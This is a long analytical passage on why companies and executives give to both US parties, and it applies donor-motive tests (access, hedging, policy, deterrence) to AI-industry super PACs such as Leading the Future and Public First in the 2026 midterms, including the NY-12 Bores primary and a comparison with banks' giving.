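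Corporate PACs are therefore mostly buying access. When a company's PAC gives equally to both parties, observers can infer very little from the split about what the company expects from the next election, and nothing about its view of AI law.

### Executives give differently from their companies

Bonica also traced the personal political donations of 4,493 directors and chief executives of the 500 largest US companies. More than four-fifths had given to a campaign, and together they had given $852 million since 1979. In 2012 they gave $213 million to state and federal elections, compared with $302 million from all 1,538 active corporate PACs.

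Very few executives hedged by giving to both sides. In the 2012 presidential election, 384 gave only to Barack Obama, 1,081 gave only to Mitt Romney, and 43 (about 3%) gave to both. That share was highest in 2008, at about 7%. Among those who gave to both candidates, over half gave one at least five times as much as the other. In contested congressional races from 1980 to 2012, executives gave to both sides in only 1% of cases.

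Well over three-quarters of executives' money came from committed partisans, people who had previously given at least 90% of their gifts to one party. The equivalent share for corporate PACs was 2–3%. Executives also tended to give more when their side was out of power, the opposite of what a donor seeking access to the majority would do. Republicans received 48% of executives' money in 2005–2006, when the party controlled Congress, and 91% in 2010, when it was trying to win back the House. Much of the 2010 money went to outside spending groups.

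The people who run a company can end up giving to both parties without anyone planning it. When Bonica added up the donations of everyone on a board, many boards looked about as balanced as a corporate PAC, because donations from Republican and Democratic directors offset each other. If one founder of an AI company gives to Republicans and another gives to Democrats, their combined donations will look like a hedge even if the two have long disagreed about politics.

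Other evidence suggests that executives do think of their companies when they donate to politicians. Kellogg Insight's *When Executives Donate to Politicians* (2020) describes a study by the economist Edoardo Teso of about 400,000 directors and executives at nearly 15,000 companies. Such donations make up nearly a fifth of all political giving, and Teso concluded that a wish for influence plays a significant part in the donors' choices. The supplementary appendix for *Mixing Motives*, another study of executives' donations, reports that executives donate differently while they hold their posts.

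Legal limits on company donations also shift some giving to executives. Fremeth, Richter and Schaufele studied 6.8 million pairings of a large company with a congressional candidate between 1991 and 2008. Once a company's PAC had given a candidate the legal maximum, its executives were 14% more likely to give to that candidate. Some donations that look personal are therefore an extension of the company's own giving.

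All of this is consistent with Bonica's result, because an executive can be a loyal partisan and still send an extra cheque to the chair of a committee that matters to the firm. In Bonica's comparison, the ideological model fitted better for 397 executives and the investor model for 27, while 366 were unclear. An outsider looking at a single executive's gift usually cannot tell which motive produced it.

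### Employees limit how far a PAC can go

A corporate PAC has to persuade employees to fund it, and many of them are partisans. Li (2018), in *How Internal Constraints Shape Interest Group Activities*, found that employees hold back donations after their PAC gives to politicians of the party they oppose. An experiment within a survey of corporate PAC donors produced the same reaction. The survey also showed that donors know how their PACs divide money between the parties.

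*Who Gives to American Trade and Professional Association Political Action Committees* surveyed donors to these PACs during the 2021–2022 elections. The PACs balance their giving between the two parties, while their donors mostly stay with one. The donors accept this because material benefits motivate them more than ideology does.

Giving to both parties costs a corporate PAC some employee contributions, so a company that does it year after year presumably wants something from both parties. Founders who spend their own money can fund one party or both without that loss.

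### Whether a balanced company is a moderate one

A company might also give to both parties because its policy positions fall between theirs. To test this, a researcher needs evidence of what the company wants that doesn't depend on whom it pays. Federal lobbying reports don't provide that evidence, but Iowa, Nebraska and Wisconsin require or allow lobbyists to declare their clients' positions on bills.

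*Moderation or Strategy?* (Thieme 2020) used those declarations to place legislators and companies on one ideological scale. The data covered almost 700 business groups and 47,000 positions on 13,000 versions of bills from 2003 to 2016, according to the Public Affairs Council's *'Sophisticated Strategies' Drive PAC Giving* (2019). Most corporations and trade associations were more conservative than their gifts suggested. They gave to both parties largely to reach politicians they disagreed with.

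Thieme's method works well for AI companies, at least in states that publish lobbying positions. If a company declares its opposition to a strict AI bill but donates to a legislator who backs it, shared belief cannot explain the donation. A position declared by the company's trade association is weaker evidence, because members often disagree.

The three states may not represent Congress, where national party loyalties are stronger. "Conservative" here summarises positions on thousands of bills, mostly about ordinary business matters, and positions on AI safety do not line up neatly with that scale. A company could be conservative on taxes, support state AI rules and give to both parties, and be sincere in all three.

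### How little the gifts seem to buy

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why companies spent so little on politics when the government decided so much. Campaigns then cost about $200 million in total. Ansolabehere and colleagues found that the puzzle remained in 2000, when campaigns raised $3 billion and the federal government spent $2 trillion. Defence contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million that year, while the government bought about $134 billion of defence equipment and services. If these contributions bought contracts, they would be among the best investments in the world, and far more companies would make them. Yet 40% of the 500 largest companies had no political action committee (PAC). PACs that did contribute gave a candidate $1,700 on average, though the limit was $10,000, and only 4% of contributions were at or near the limit.

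Ansolabehere and colleagues then reviewed nearly 40 studies of whether PAC gifts change votes in Congress. In three-quarters of the tests, gifts had no statistically significant effect or appeared to push votes the wrong way. They also ran their own test on House members' voting scores from the US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, for 1978 to 1994. The scores run from 0 to 100. With the usual method, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs moved a member's score by at most 2 points, while replacing the member with one from the other party moved it by more than 30. When they compared each member only with the same member in other years, the effect of the money disappeared.

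They explain political giving as mostly a form of participation, like giving to charity. Individuals supply most of the money, in small sums, because they care about politics and can afford it. Interest groups therefore have little leverage, since candidates can raise money elsewhere. Companies may still get a modest return, meetings, or a slightly friendlier Congress, and some executives may just enjoy the events.

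There are good reasons to doubt this argument. Companies may give little even if each gift pays well because their PACs run short of willing donors, as Li's findings on employees suggest. Companies can also seek influence in ways that PAC totals don't capture. NBER's *Corporate Money in Politics* describes research finding that corporate foundations were over four times more likely to give grants to nonprofits with a politician on the board than to comparable nonprofits. The researchers estimated that about $1.3 billion of corporate charitable giving in 2014 may have had political motives, nearly four times what PACs gave candidates in a year.

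Floor votes may also be the wrong thing to study. A company gains more if a chair never schedules a harmful bill than if the bill is narrowly defeated, and an unscheduled bill leaves no vote to analyze. *When Are Agenda Setters Valuable?* (Fouirnaies 2017) therefore studies how much more companies give to committee chairs and party leaders, who control which bills come up.

Donations may influence whole parties as well as individual politicians. *Either with Us or Against Us* reports that members of Congress are more likely to vote with a company whose donations favour their party, even when the company gave nothing to their own campaigns, and less likely to side with one that funds mostly the other party. This party effect was larger than the effect of receiving a donation themselves. A company that favours one party therefore gains support there but loses it in the other, so it has a reason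 to donate to both if neither is likely to stay in control for long.

### An experiment on access

In most of these studies, donors choose whom to fund, which makes the effect of their money hard to measure. If companies give to friendly legislators, the gifts will seem to buy friendliness that was already there. If they give mainly to doubtful legislators, the money may seem useless even when it works. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) avoids this problem by using an experiment.

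In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group, asked 191 House offices for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. All the offices belonged to members of one party who had not yet cosponsored the bill. The researchers sorted them into groups of three similar offices and randomly picked one in each group to receive an email saying that local campaign donors wanted to meet. The others received the same email, but with the attendees described as local constituents. Everybody who wanted to attend was both a donor and a constituent.

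Donors were no more likely to get a meeting. About 52% of offices in the donor group offered one, against 57% in the constituent group. But donors met more senior people. In the donor group, 8 of 64 offices (12.5%) offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, against 3 of 127 (2.4%) in the constituent group. For all senior staff together, the figures were 18.8% and 5.5%. The number of such meetings was small, but chance alone would produce gaps this large less than one time in a hundred. The evidence that donors met the members themselves more often was weaker.

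The emails did not claim that anyone had given to the member being contacted, so staff were responding to the news that these people gave money to campaigns in general. A company may therefore gain access to politicians it has never funded, if their staff know it funds others. A meeting with a chief of staff is an opportunity to persuade, but the experiment was too small to detect whether anyone was persuaded. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, and the share was the same in both groups.

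### Whether corporate giving has become more partisan

Research has not yet settled whether companies' giving became more partisan in the 2024 and 2026 elections. Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2024, so companies seeking access would have given them more afterwards even if the companies' beliefs hadn't changed. Growing Republican totals in 2025 could therefore reflect either a real shift to the right or the usual premium for the majority party that Cox and Magar measured. An observer can tell which only after control changes, by checking whether the money changes with it.

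Companies also react to reputational risk. *The Price of Political Ties* (2026) examined corporate PAC gifts to House candidates from 2000 to 2024 and found that gifts to Republicans temporarily fell by 70.3% after fatal school shootings, when ties to opponents of gun control became embarrassing. Because a few months of unusually one-sided giving can reflect recent news, a fair comparison must cover whole election cycles. If an AI company pauses its giving after an accident or a lawsuit, its strategy may not have changed.

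### What changes when the money has no limit

Most of this evidence comes from gifts too small to decide an election, so it is a poor guide to how super PACs behave. A corporate PAC has little reason to give in a close race if its money won't change the result. The company might want to influence who wins, but contribution limits make trying pointless. Without those limits, its preference for safe incumbents may disappear.

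Yet most large companies did not rush to spend on elections after Citizens United allowed it. Bonica counted only $15 million of corporate spending on independent advertising in 2010 and $75 million in 2012, when federal elections cost about $6 billion. Nearly $20 million of the 2012 money came through shell companies that individuals used to hide their names. Some firms may have feared a consumer boycott like the one the retailer Target faced in 2010 after it gave $150,000 to a group that backed a Republican candidate for governor of Minnesota.

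Bonica suggested that disagreements inside companies also held them back from giving to outside groups. A board with both Democrats and Republicans can easily agree on lobbying, but not on a campaign to defeat a candidate. The three largest corporate spenders of 2012 were private companies, each under the control of a major Republican donor. Labour unions, whose leaders are far more united politically, spent $105 million on independent advertising that year. Bonica could not test the idea properly, because only two of the 500 largest companies had given to outside groups.

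The donors who matter most to AI super PACs are founders and investors who control their own money, so they resemble the executives and private owners Bonica studied more than they resemble a corporate PAC. Those executives rarely gave to both parties, so personal loyalty to a party does not easily explain a network with one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats. The remaining explanations are a shared policy position, deterrence, hedging or a combination of them. A donor who wants a particular AI law needs votes from both parties in the Senate, and would fund both arms regardless of who wins.

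The most useful check is how the network treats politicians who disagree with it. If it cares about policy, it should back supporters and attack opponents in both parties. If it wants good relations with whoever wins, it should also be willing to help powerful politicians who doubt its position, and avoid antagonizing likely winners. Super PACs must report whether each advertisement supports or opposes a candidate, so outsiders can count both kinds.

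Studies of capped gifts cannot test deterrence, because a PAC's contribution can only help its recipient, and deterrence works partly through politicians the donor never spends money on. Kalla and Broockman compare research that counts only the money spent to a police force that counts only the guns fired in robberies. A super PAC with $50 million in the bank may influence a legislator who sees it attack a colleague, even if it spends nothing in that legislator's race. To detect this effect, researchers would have to compare each legislator's statements and votes on AI before and after the attack. Even then, other news might have changed the legislators' minds.

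Snyder's equation is also weaker when spending is unlimited, because a donor who gives $5,000 can treat a candidate's odds as fixed, but one who spends $5 million may change them. When a super PAC backs a winner, it may have predicted the win or helped cause it. The networks' published win rates help little in telling which, because a committee can raise its rate by spending on candidates who were going to win anyway. An estimate of the odds from before the spending began, such as an early poll, is much better evidence.

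There are also few cases to study. Fouirnaies and Hall had hundreds of thousands of observations, so a few odd decisions made no difference. A super PAC may enter a few dozen races in an election, and a single donor or consultant may choose most of them. No statistical test can reliably separate five or six motives with so little data, so a researcher has to examine the races one by one, looking especially for choices that only one motive would explain. Money for both candidates in the same general election would be strong evidence of hedging. An expensive attack on a member who was sure to win would point to deterrence.

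The access motive takes longest to judge because the evidence comes only from donors' gifts in the two years after a chamber changes hands. Corporate PACs will probably shift toward the new majority within the next election cycle, as they did after 2006. A super PAC's donors might do the same, or they might keep backing the same people, now in the minority, because they agree with them.

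## Applying the tests to the 2026 midterms

Leading the Future and Public First each run one arm per party, which could reflect either hedging or support for a policy. One can distinguish these motives by how evenly each network spent, which races it chose and how it treated politicians who disagreed with it. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to Stan.

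### How evenly each network spent

A simple measure of how evenly a donor treats the two parties is

balance = 1 − |R − D| / (R + D)

where R is the money spent to benefit Republicans and D is the money spent to benefit Democrats. Equal sums give 1, and spending on only one party gives 0. A donor who spends $3 million on Republicans and $1 million on Democrats scores 0.5. So does a donor who does the reverse, because the measure ignores which party got more.

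Citation Needed's *Networks*, part of a tracker run by Molly White, totals by party the spending that super PACs report for and against candidates. By early July 2026, Leading the Future had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans, $7.2 million supporting Democrats and $8 million opposing Democrats. Counting the $8 million as help for Republicans would be hasty. It gives a balance of 0.59 and makes the network appear to strongly favour Republicans.

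But all of the $8 million went against Alex Bores in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. The seat is safely Democratic, so the attack could only help another Democrat. Citation Needed's *Spending by crypto and AI PACs* warns about this mistake and sorts attacks by the candidate they probably helped. Counting the $8 million as help for Democrats raises the balance to 0.76 and makes Democrats the favoured party, with 62% of the money.

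| Network and method | For Republicans | For Democrats | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, early July, attack on Bores counted for Republicans | $17.3m | $7.2m | 0.59 |
| Leading the Future, early July, attack counted for Democrats | $9.3m | $15.2m | 0.76 |
| Leading the Future, early July, without the Bores race | $9.3m | $7.2m | 0.87 |
| Public First, early July | $4.8m | $15.6m | 0.47 |
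| Public First, to December 1 | $7.9m | $18.5m | 0.60 |
| Public First, to December 1, without the Bores race | $7.9m | $3.5m | 0.61 |

Public First's December figures come from *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), two pages of a tracker run by Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI. They are based on the assumption that all of each arm's spending helped its own party. Leaving out the Bores race hardly changes Public First's balance, but the network goes from giving 70% of its money to Democrats to giving 69% to Republicans. The balance should therefore always appear beside each party's share.

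The balance also depends on when it is measured. Public First's fell from 0.88 in early June to 0.47 a month later because the network spent heavily on Bores before the primary. Judging the network's motives by its balance would therefore have led to different conclusions on the two dates, although its aims had presumably stayed the same.

Meta's committees are harder to score. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an anonymous tracker that logs individual filings, found only $1.9 million of spending by June 22. Most of it went to state races in Texas and the rest to Illinois. If the Texas money all helped Republicans and the Illinois money all helped Democrats, the balance would be about 0.55, but one more large purchase could change that completely. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that more than $20 million of AI money had reached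 state races by August, mostly from Meta and Google. That total is not broken down by party.

### The largest donors' own gifts

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, so their gifts have the same balance as the network's spending. Greg and Anna Brockman also gave it $25 million, but they gave another $25 million to Trump's super PAC. If their gift to the network is divided in proportion to its spending, they gave about $34.5 million to help Republicans and $15.5 million to help Democrats, a balance of 0.62. If only the gift to Trump's super PAC counts, the balance is 0.

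Elon Musk's balance is 0 by any method. In December 2025 he gave $5 million each to the main super PACs of the Senate and House Republican leaders, and he put another $2.9 million into his own political group, according to *AI, crypto and Trump super PACs stash millions*.

Some smaller donors split their money evenly between the parties, which gives them a balance score of 1. Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, gave $100,000 each to Public First's Democratic and Republican arms. Todor Markov, whose listed employer is Meta's AI lab, gave $50,000 to each. Individual researchers gain little from having an ally in office whichever party wins. They more likely want stronger AI safeguards and gave to support candidates in both parties who might vote for those safeguards. A high balance score is therefore weak evidence of hedging, while a very low one is fairly good evidence against it.

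The balance of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied, also depended on how attacks were counted. Citation Needed's figures from early June give a balance of 0.61 if Fairshake's attacks on Democrats count as help for Republicans, and 0.93 if they count as help for other Democrats. The second method is right for that date because nearly all the attacks came in Illinois's Democratic primaries.

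### The race for New York's 12th District

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. When he ran for Congress, Leading the Future made him its main target. CNBC reports that the network backs the final law but opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stricter version.

Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, had spent $2.4 million against Bores by late March and reported another $2.13 million in a single filing in early June. Jobs and Democracy, Public First's Democratic arm, spent less at first. Its total for Bores was about $3.9 million on June 10, thirteen days before the vote, according to Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). By June 19 it had passed Think Big. Most of its spending came in the last two weeks.

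Other groups also supported Bores. By early June, You Can Push Back had spent $1.9 million and Dream NYC about $580,000, according to Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary*. The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen funds You Can Push Back, which works mainly on AI regulation. Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee, gave $290,000 of the roughly $400,000 that Dream NYC had raised by the end of March, according to Transformer's *Dream NYC* (2026). The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that two Democratic operatives had formed that month to oppose Leading the Future, added $285,000.

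Published totals for the race range from $18.9 million to $27 million. Most of the gap comes from what each source counted:

| Source | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* | $18.9m | The two networks, up to the day before the vote |
| Sledge | $21.3m | The two networks, whole campaign |
| Transformer | $23.2m | The two networks, with later filings |
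| Rogelberg | $27m | All AI groups on both sides |

*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the highest total, with about $19 million spent supporting Bores and $8 million opposing him. Sources agree closely on the opposing amount, which Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) puts at $8.16 million. White reports that Jobs and Democracy spent $13 million supporting Bores, while Transformer reports $15 million. Neither explains the difference, but one tracker may have counted filings that the committee later replaced, or the other may have missed some.

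A corrected filing did cause an error in Illinois. *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026), an Associated Press story from March 18, reported that Jobs and Democracy had spent about $1 million against Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman. According to the anonymous tracker, the committee had amended that amount to zero eleven days before the story ran. White's figures likewise show no Public First spending against any Democrat. National totals also vary, with Jenkins giving $55.5 million for AI spending on federal races in mid-August and KERA News (2026), using figures from the research group OpenSecrets, giving $43.3 million for congressional races a week later.

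Some spending also appears under another group's name. According to the anonymous tracker, which cites Punchbowl News, Public First Action gave $500,000 to Abundant Future, a super PAC that was opposing the Democrat Saikat Chakrabarti in California. A count of spending by Public First's own committees would miss this money.

Micah Lasher, another state legislator, won the June 23 primary with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. It is hard to say what effect the AI money had, because people expected Lasher to win anyway and the former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, he told the AI companies that he "won't be taking my cues from either of you" and promised to pursue much the same rules as Bores.

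Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost, but the winner did not agree with the group either. Public First's organisers took the race as proof of a backlash. They said they had raised $20 million in ten days around the vote because donors were angry at the attacks, according to Axios. Bores drew a similar lesson, telling Jenkins that AI moves both donors and voters because, unlike cryptocurrency, it affects almost everyone.

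Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group and used to work at Google, thought that neither network had reached its goal but that both were sending a message to other politicians. Leading the Future was signaling that anyone who pushes AI rules without the industry's input will become a target, while Public First was signaling that it will support those who push such rules.

That reading fits the tests for deterrence. Bores had taken an unwelcome position, and the network spent far more attacking him than it spent on any other House race, although he was probably going to lose. But of the 17 candidates Think Big had spent money on by December 1, Bores was the only one it opposed. Legislators may remember one expensive warning for years, but if no second attack follows, many could decide that it was a special case.

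### Safe seats and contested seats

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42% of it on the Bores race. Sledge used independent ratings to classify the races and found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. White reports in *Election results* that crypto and AI groups together put $92.4 million of their $112 million in general election money into competitive races. But more than $64 million of crypto money went into a single Senate race, in Ohio, so the combined totals are a poor guide to what the AI groups did.

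A donor trying to decide which party controls Congress would have spent money in contested races, which these networks avoided. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public dislikes data centres and AI. The networks may also have wanted to support candidates who were certain to win.

Money can still be part of an electoral strategy when it goes into the primary for a safe seat. Texas had many such open seats in 2026 because of retirements and redistricting. Leading the Future's Republican arm, American Mission, spent about $747,000 for Chris Gober in a crowded primary for a retiring member's seat, according to The Texas Tribune. The group paid for nearly half of all the advertising for Gober, who won. It stayed out of the first round of Tom Sell's primary, in which Sell won 40% of the vote, more than double anyone else's share. It then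 spent $579,000 in the runoff, which Sell won by 66% to 34%. The Gober spending looks like an electoral strategy, while the Sell spending looks much more like backing a likely winner.

If the network was hedging, it should also have moved money towards Democrats in the autumn, since Kovacevich had said in June that they were poised to take over Congress. Between early July and December, Think Big's spending in support of Democrats grew by about $3.4 million, some of which may have gone to late primaries. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, so at most about a third of that supported Democrats. The network's spending shifted towards Republicans as Democrats' chances improved.

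Leading the Future also does not seem to have spent money to support both candidates in any general election. None of the 16 Democrats whom Think Big supported faced an opponent whom American Mission reportedly supported.

### Whom the networks and donors chose

Eleven of those 16 Democrats were sitting members of Congress, and they received about 56% of the $10.6 million that Think Big spent on support. But its three largest beneficiaries, Jackson, Melissa Bean and Ben McAdams, were all former members trying to return. A group seeking access would not have put them first, because they had no vote or committee post and could not help a donor until they won. Brian Roberts, who teaches government at the University of Texas, told The Texas Tribune that the strategy is to elect "kindred spirits". He said new members may have little influence and that much depends on which committees they join.

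The choice of incumbents looks more like access-seeking. Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles most technology bills. She has repeatedly sponsored the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make companies assess the effects of their automated decision systems. Leading the Future wants light regulation but spent about $290,000 to support her, which counts against a pure policy motive because her record does not match its aims. One expenditure of this size is limited evidence, though, and Clarke might still agree with the network on a single national law.

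Two rival networks sometimes backed the same candidate. In Oklahoma's Republican Senate primary, Public First spent $808,341 supporting Kevin Hern and Leading the Future spent $473,518, according to Transformer's *OK Senate*. Hern was the strong favourite. In Florida, Leading the Future pledged $5 million to support Byron Donalds, the Republican frontrunner for governor, while Public First ran advertisements praising his apparent opposition to federal preemption, a policy Leading the Future supports. The networks cannot both be right about what Donalds would do, so at least one was probably buying goodwill from a likely winner or hoping to make him commit to a clearer position.

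AI companies and executives also gave directly to candidates. Citation Needed's *Elections* lists races that had no super PAC spending, and the 20 candidates there with the most crypto and AI money received a total of about $2 million from AI donors. Ten were Republicans and ten were Democrats, and the balance was 0.84. Sixteen were incumbents. Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson received $108,887, and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries received $104,300. Giving nearly equal sums to the leaders of both parties is typical of donors seeking access.

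In North Carolina's Senate race, AI donors gave $99,500 to the Democrat Roy Cooper and $37,000 to the Republican Michael Whatley. This split may not be hedging, because the totals combine many donors, each of whom may have backed only one candidate, as in Snyder's model. The FEC's records of individual gifts would show whether any particular donor gave to both.

### Advertisements that leave out AI

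By August, the Tech Oversight Project had collected more than 175 of these groups' advertisements, and most did not discuss AI as a campaign issue, Jenkins reports. In Texas, American Mission's advertisement for Gober called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to defeat China. In Illinois, groups funded by the same donors ran advertisements with promises to fight the Trump administration.

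The reason is partly practical. An NBC News poll in March found that 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, so an industry group gains little from advertisements about AI. Rogelberg reports that AI also ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters. An advertisement about Trump or the cost of living is more likely to win votes.

Such advertisements do little to reveal a donor's motive, because a donor with any of the motives would use whatever message works. They do weaken one claim the networks could make after a victory, since a member who won on a promise to fight Trump has no mandate from voters to block state AI laws. Politicians still know who paid, so the spending can deter them from opposing the industry even if no voter connects the advertisements with AI. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told The Texas Tribune that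 policymakers will probably listen to an industry that spends this much and may be afraid of angering it.

### What happened on November 3

Democrats won control of Congress, as Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports. The general election went badly for the AI groups. Most Republicans backed by either side lost, according to a Fortune tally of the closest races that Stan cites. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, gives the results race by race:

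| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1m or $4.8m for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost to Annie Andrews (D) |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1m for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost to Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost to Troy Jackson (D) |
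| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Hinson lost to Josh Turek (D) |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Marshall lost to Adam Hamilton (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Ricketts won |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost to Shomari Figures (D) |
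| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel (D) |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost to Don Davis (D) |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group outside the two main networks. All four of its Senate candidates in the table lost.

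Stan puts the spending for Graham in South Carolina at $4.8 million, and White puts it at $4.1 million. White's figure covers the primary runoff and the general election, while Stan's may include later filings. This was the most the AI industry spent on a competitive general election. The spending may not have been risky at first, since South Carolina had not elected a Democratic senator since 1998. Graham's opponent, Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". On election night, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

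The AI money did not necessarily cause these defeats. Republicans also did badly in races where AI groups spent nothing, and a national swing against the president's party is normal in midterms. Still, several million dollars could not protect a candidate against a swing of that size.

### Why high win rates say little about influence

The networks' high win rates in the primaries are weak evidence that their spending changed the results. By early July, 25 of the 26 Leading the Future candidates whose primaries had taken place had won, according to CNBC, and Bores was the only Public First candidate who had lost. If each of the 26 had started with a 90% chance, about 23 would be expected to win without any help. White calls spending on near-certain winners "back the winners" and says it lets a group reward loyalty as well as improve its win rate.

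Win rates also count a cheap race the same as an expensive one. In primaries for 88 seats, crypto and AI groups got the result they wanted in 80, or 91%, but only 72% of their money was on the winning side. Their losses were concentrated in the races where they spent the most, which are also the races where money was most likely to change the result.

The definition of a win can also mislead. Citation Needed typically counts a win when a supported candidate wins or an opposed candidate loses. By that standard the effort to defeat Bores succeeded, although the winner promised similar AI rules. A fuller test would also check how the winner votes on AI bills, which isn't possible until the new Congress sits.

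### What it cost to support both sides

Leading the Future has links to both parties, and NBC News reported that the White House was angry about its Democratic ties. One of its leaders, Vlasto, had worked for Schumer, and its Democratic arm was spending to elect Democrats. A donor whose main aim was access to the Trump administration would probably have avoided those ties. The pro-Trump Innovation Council Action gives donors a way to help the industry without helping any Democrat.

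The network also caused trouble inside OpenAI. Leading the Future had said the Brockmans would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026, but the second half never came. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told OpenAI staff in June that he had no plans to give more and felt terrible that the super PAC had become a distraction for them. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had published a statement that no outside political group spoke for it. Employees had criticised the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, and in July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for the rival Guardrails Alliance. The Guardrails Alliance credits pressure from inside and outside the company for Brockman's decision. He has not confirmed that, but he said in May that he disagreed with some of the network's spending.

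Stan reports that Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Charles (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, treated the remark as an admission of failure. Altman had reasons to distance OpenAI from an unpopular super PAC that its president had funded, so the remark is weak evidence about what the money achieved. It is better evidence that the harm to OpenAI had come to exceed the benefits Altman could see.

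### A verdict for each donor

Leading the Future spent mostly to advance a policy. It wants a single national law, which needs votes from both parties, and the Democrats it supported most were newcomers or former members rather than powerful incumbents. It also opposed Bores as a deterrent, and some of its spending on favourites looks like an attempt to gain access. There is little sign that it hedged across parties, because it never openly paid for both sides of a race and gave less to Democrats when they were about to win.

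Public First also backed a policy, but it spent most of its money protecting one ally, Bores. This was the counterpart of deterrence, meant to reassure other politicians that they could safely support AI rules. Public First also attacked an incumbent Republican in a close race, which a group that wanted friends in both parties would have avoided. Its spending on candidates favoured to win, like Hern and Ricketts, looks more like access-seeking, so it seems to have had that motive too, even though it asks for stricter rules.

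Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action are consistent with supporting a policy, although a company that already does much of what it wants the law to require may also gain from that law. Anthropic's employee-funded PAC promised to give to both parties, which is normal for companies seeking access to lawmakers.

The verdict on the network Andreessen and Horowitz funded also applies to them. The Brockmans are a mixed case. Their gift to Leading the Future supported a policy, but their gift to Trump's super PAC came after he had won the last term the Constitution allows, so it could not help him win another. They may have given to gain goodwill, or because they supported Trump and other Republicans. Musk was a partisan donor in 2025 and 2026, and nothing in his giving suggests he was hedging.

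Meta's motive remains unclear. Its focus on state legislators suggests an electoral strategy, but most of the $65 million it set aside had not appeared as spending by the summer. The direct gifts from AI companies and executives to the leaders of both parties are the clearest case of access-seeking in the record.

### The test that starts in January 2027

After Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, changes in Leading the Future's giving can show whether it is seeking access or supporting a policy, which the 2026 spending could not. Bonica found that corporate PACs moved towards Democrats after the party won Congress in 2006. By early July, Leading the Future had given Democrats 44% of its money outside the Bores race. If that share rises well above half, and the new money goes to committee chairs who doubt the case for preemption, the network is seeking access. If it keeps funding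 the same Republicans in the minority, support for a policy is the better explanation.

The same test applies in reverse to Public First. In July 2026 it announced $15 million to support a dozen Republican members of Congress whom it considered friendly to AI safeguards. If it drops them once they lose power, that would suggest it had wanted access to the majority. Leading the Future ended the elections with just over $20 million, so it can spend early. Super PACs that file twice a year must report on the first half of 2027 by July 31, but corporate PAC gifts to the new committee chairs may show the direction of giving sooner.

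## What followed from banks' political spending

AI companies have spent heavily in only one election cycle, which is too short a time to see what happens to the rules they face. Banks have given to both parties for decades, so their record is longer. Congress wrote one set of bank rules after the 2008 financial crisis, and members of both parties loosened it in 2018. A large bank failed in 2023, and regulators are loosening the rules again in 2026.

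### Whom financial firms paid before and after the crisis

Mortgage lenders greatly increased their campaign contributions and lobbying between 2001 and 2006. *Seven Questions about Political Influence and the Financial Crisis* cites a Wall Street Journal report that two of them, Ameriquest and Countrywide, spent millions of dollars from 2002 through 2006 to defeat bills against predatory lending. *The Political Economy of the Subprime Mortgage Credit Expansion* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, 2013) found that from 2002 the industry increasingly gave to House members who represented many subprime borrowers, meaning people with weak credit records. Because these borrowers wanted loans and the lenders wanted to make them, it is hard to tell which group a member was trying to please by voting for easier lending.

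The securities industry's political giving shifted towards Republicans after the financial crisis. In the 2008 elections, people and PACs in the industry gave more than half of their money to Democrats, who already controlled Congress and were favoured to win the White House. By 2012, after Democrats had passed new financial rules, about two-thirds went to Republicans. Goldman Sachs employees gave Barack Obama about $1 million in 2008 and gave Mitt Romney about the same when he ran against Obama in 2012.

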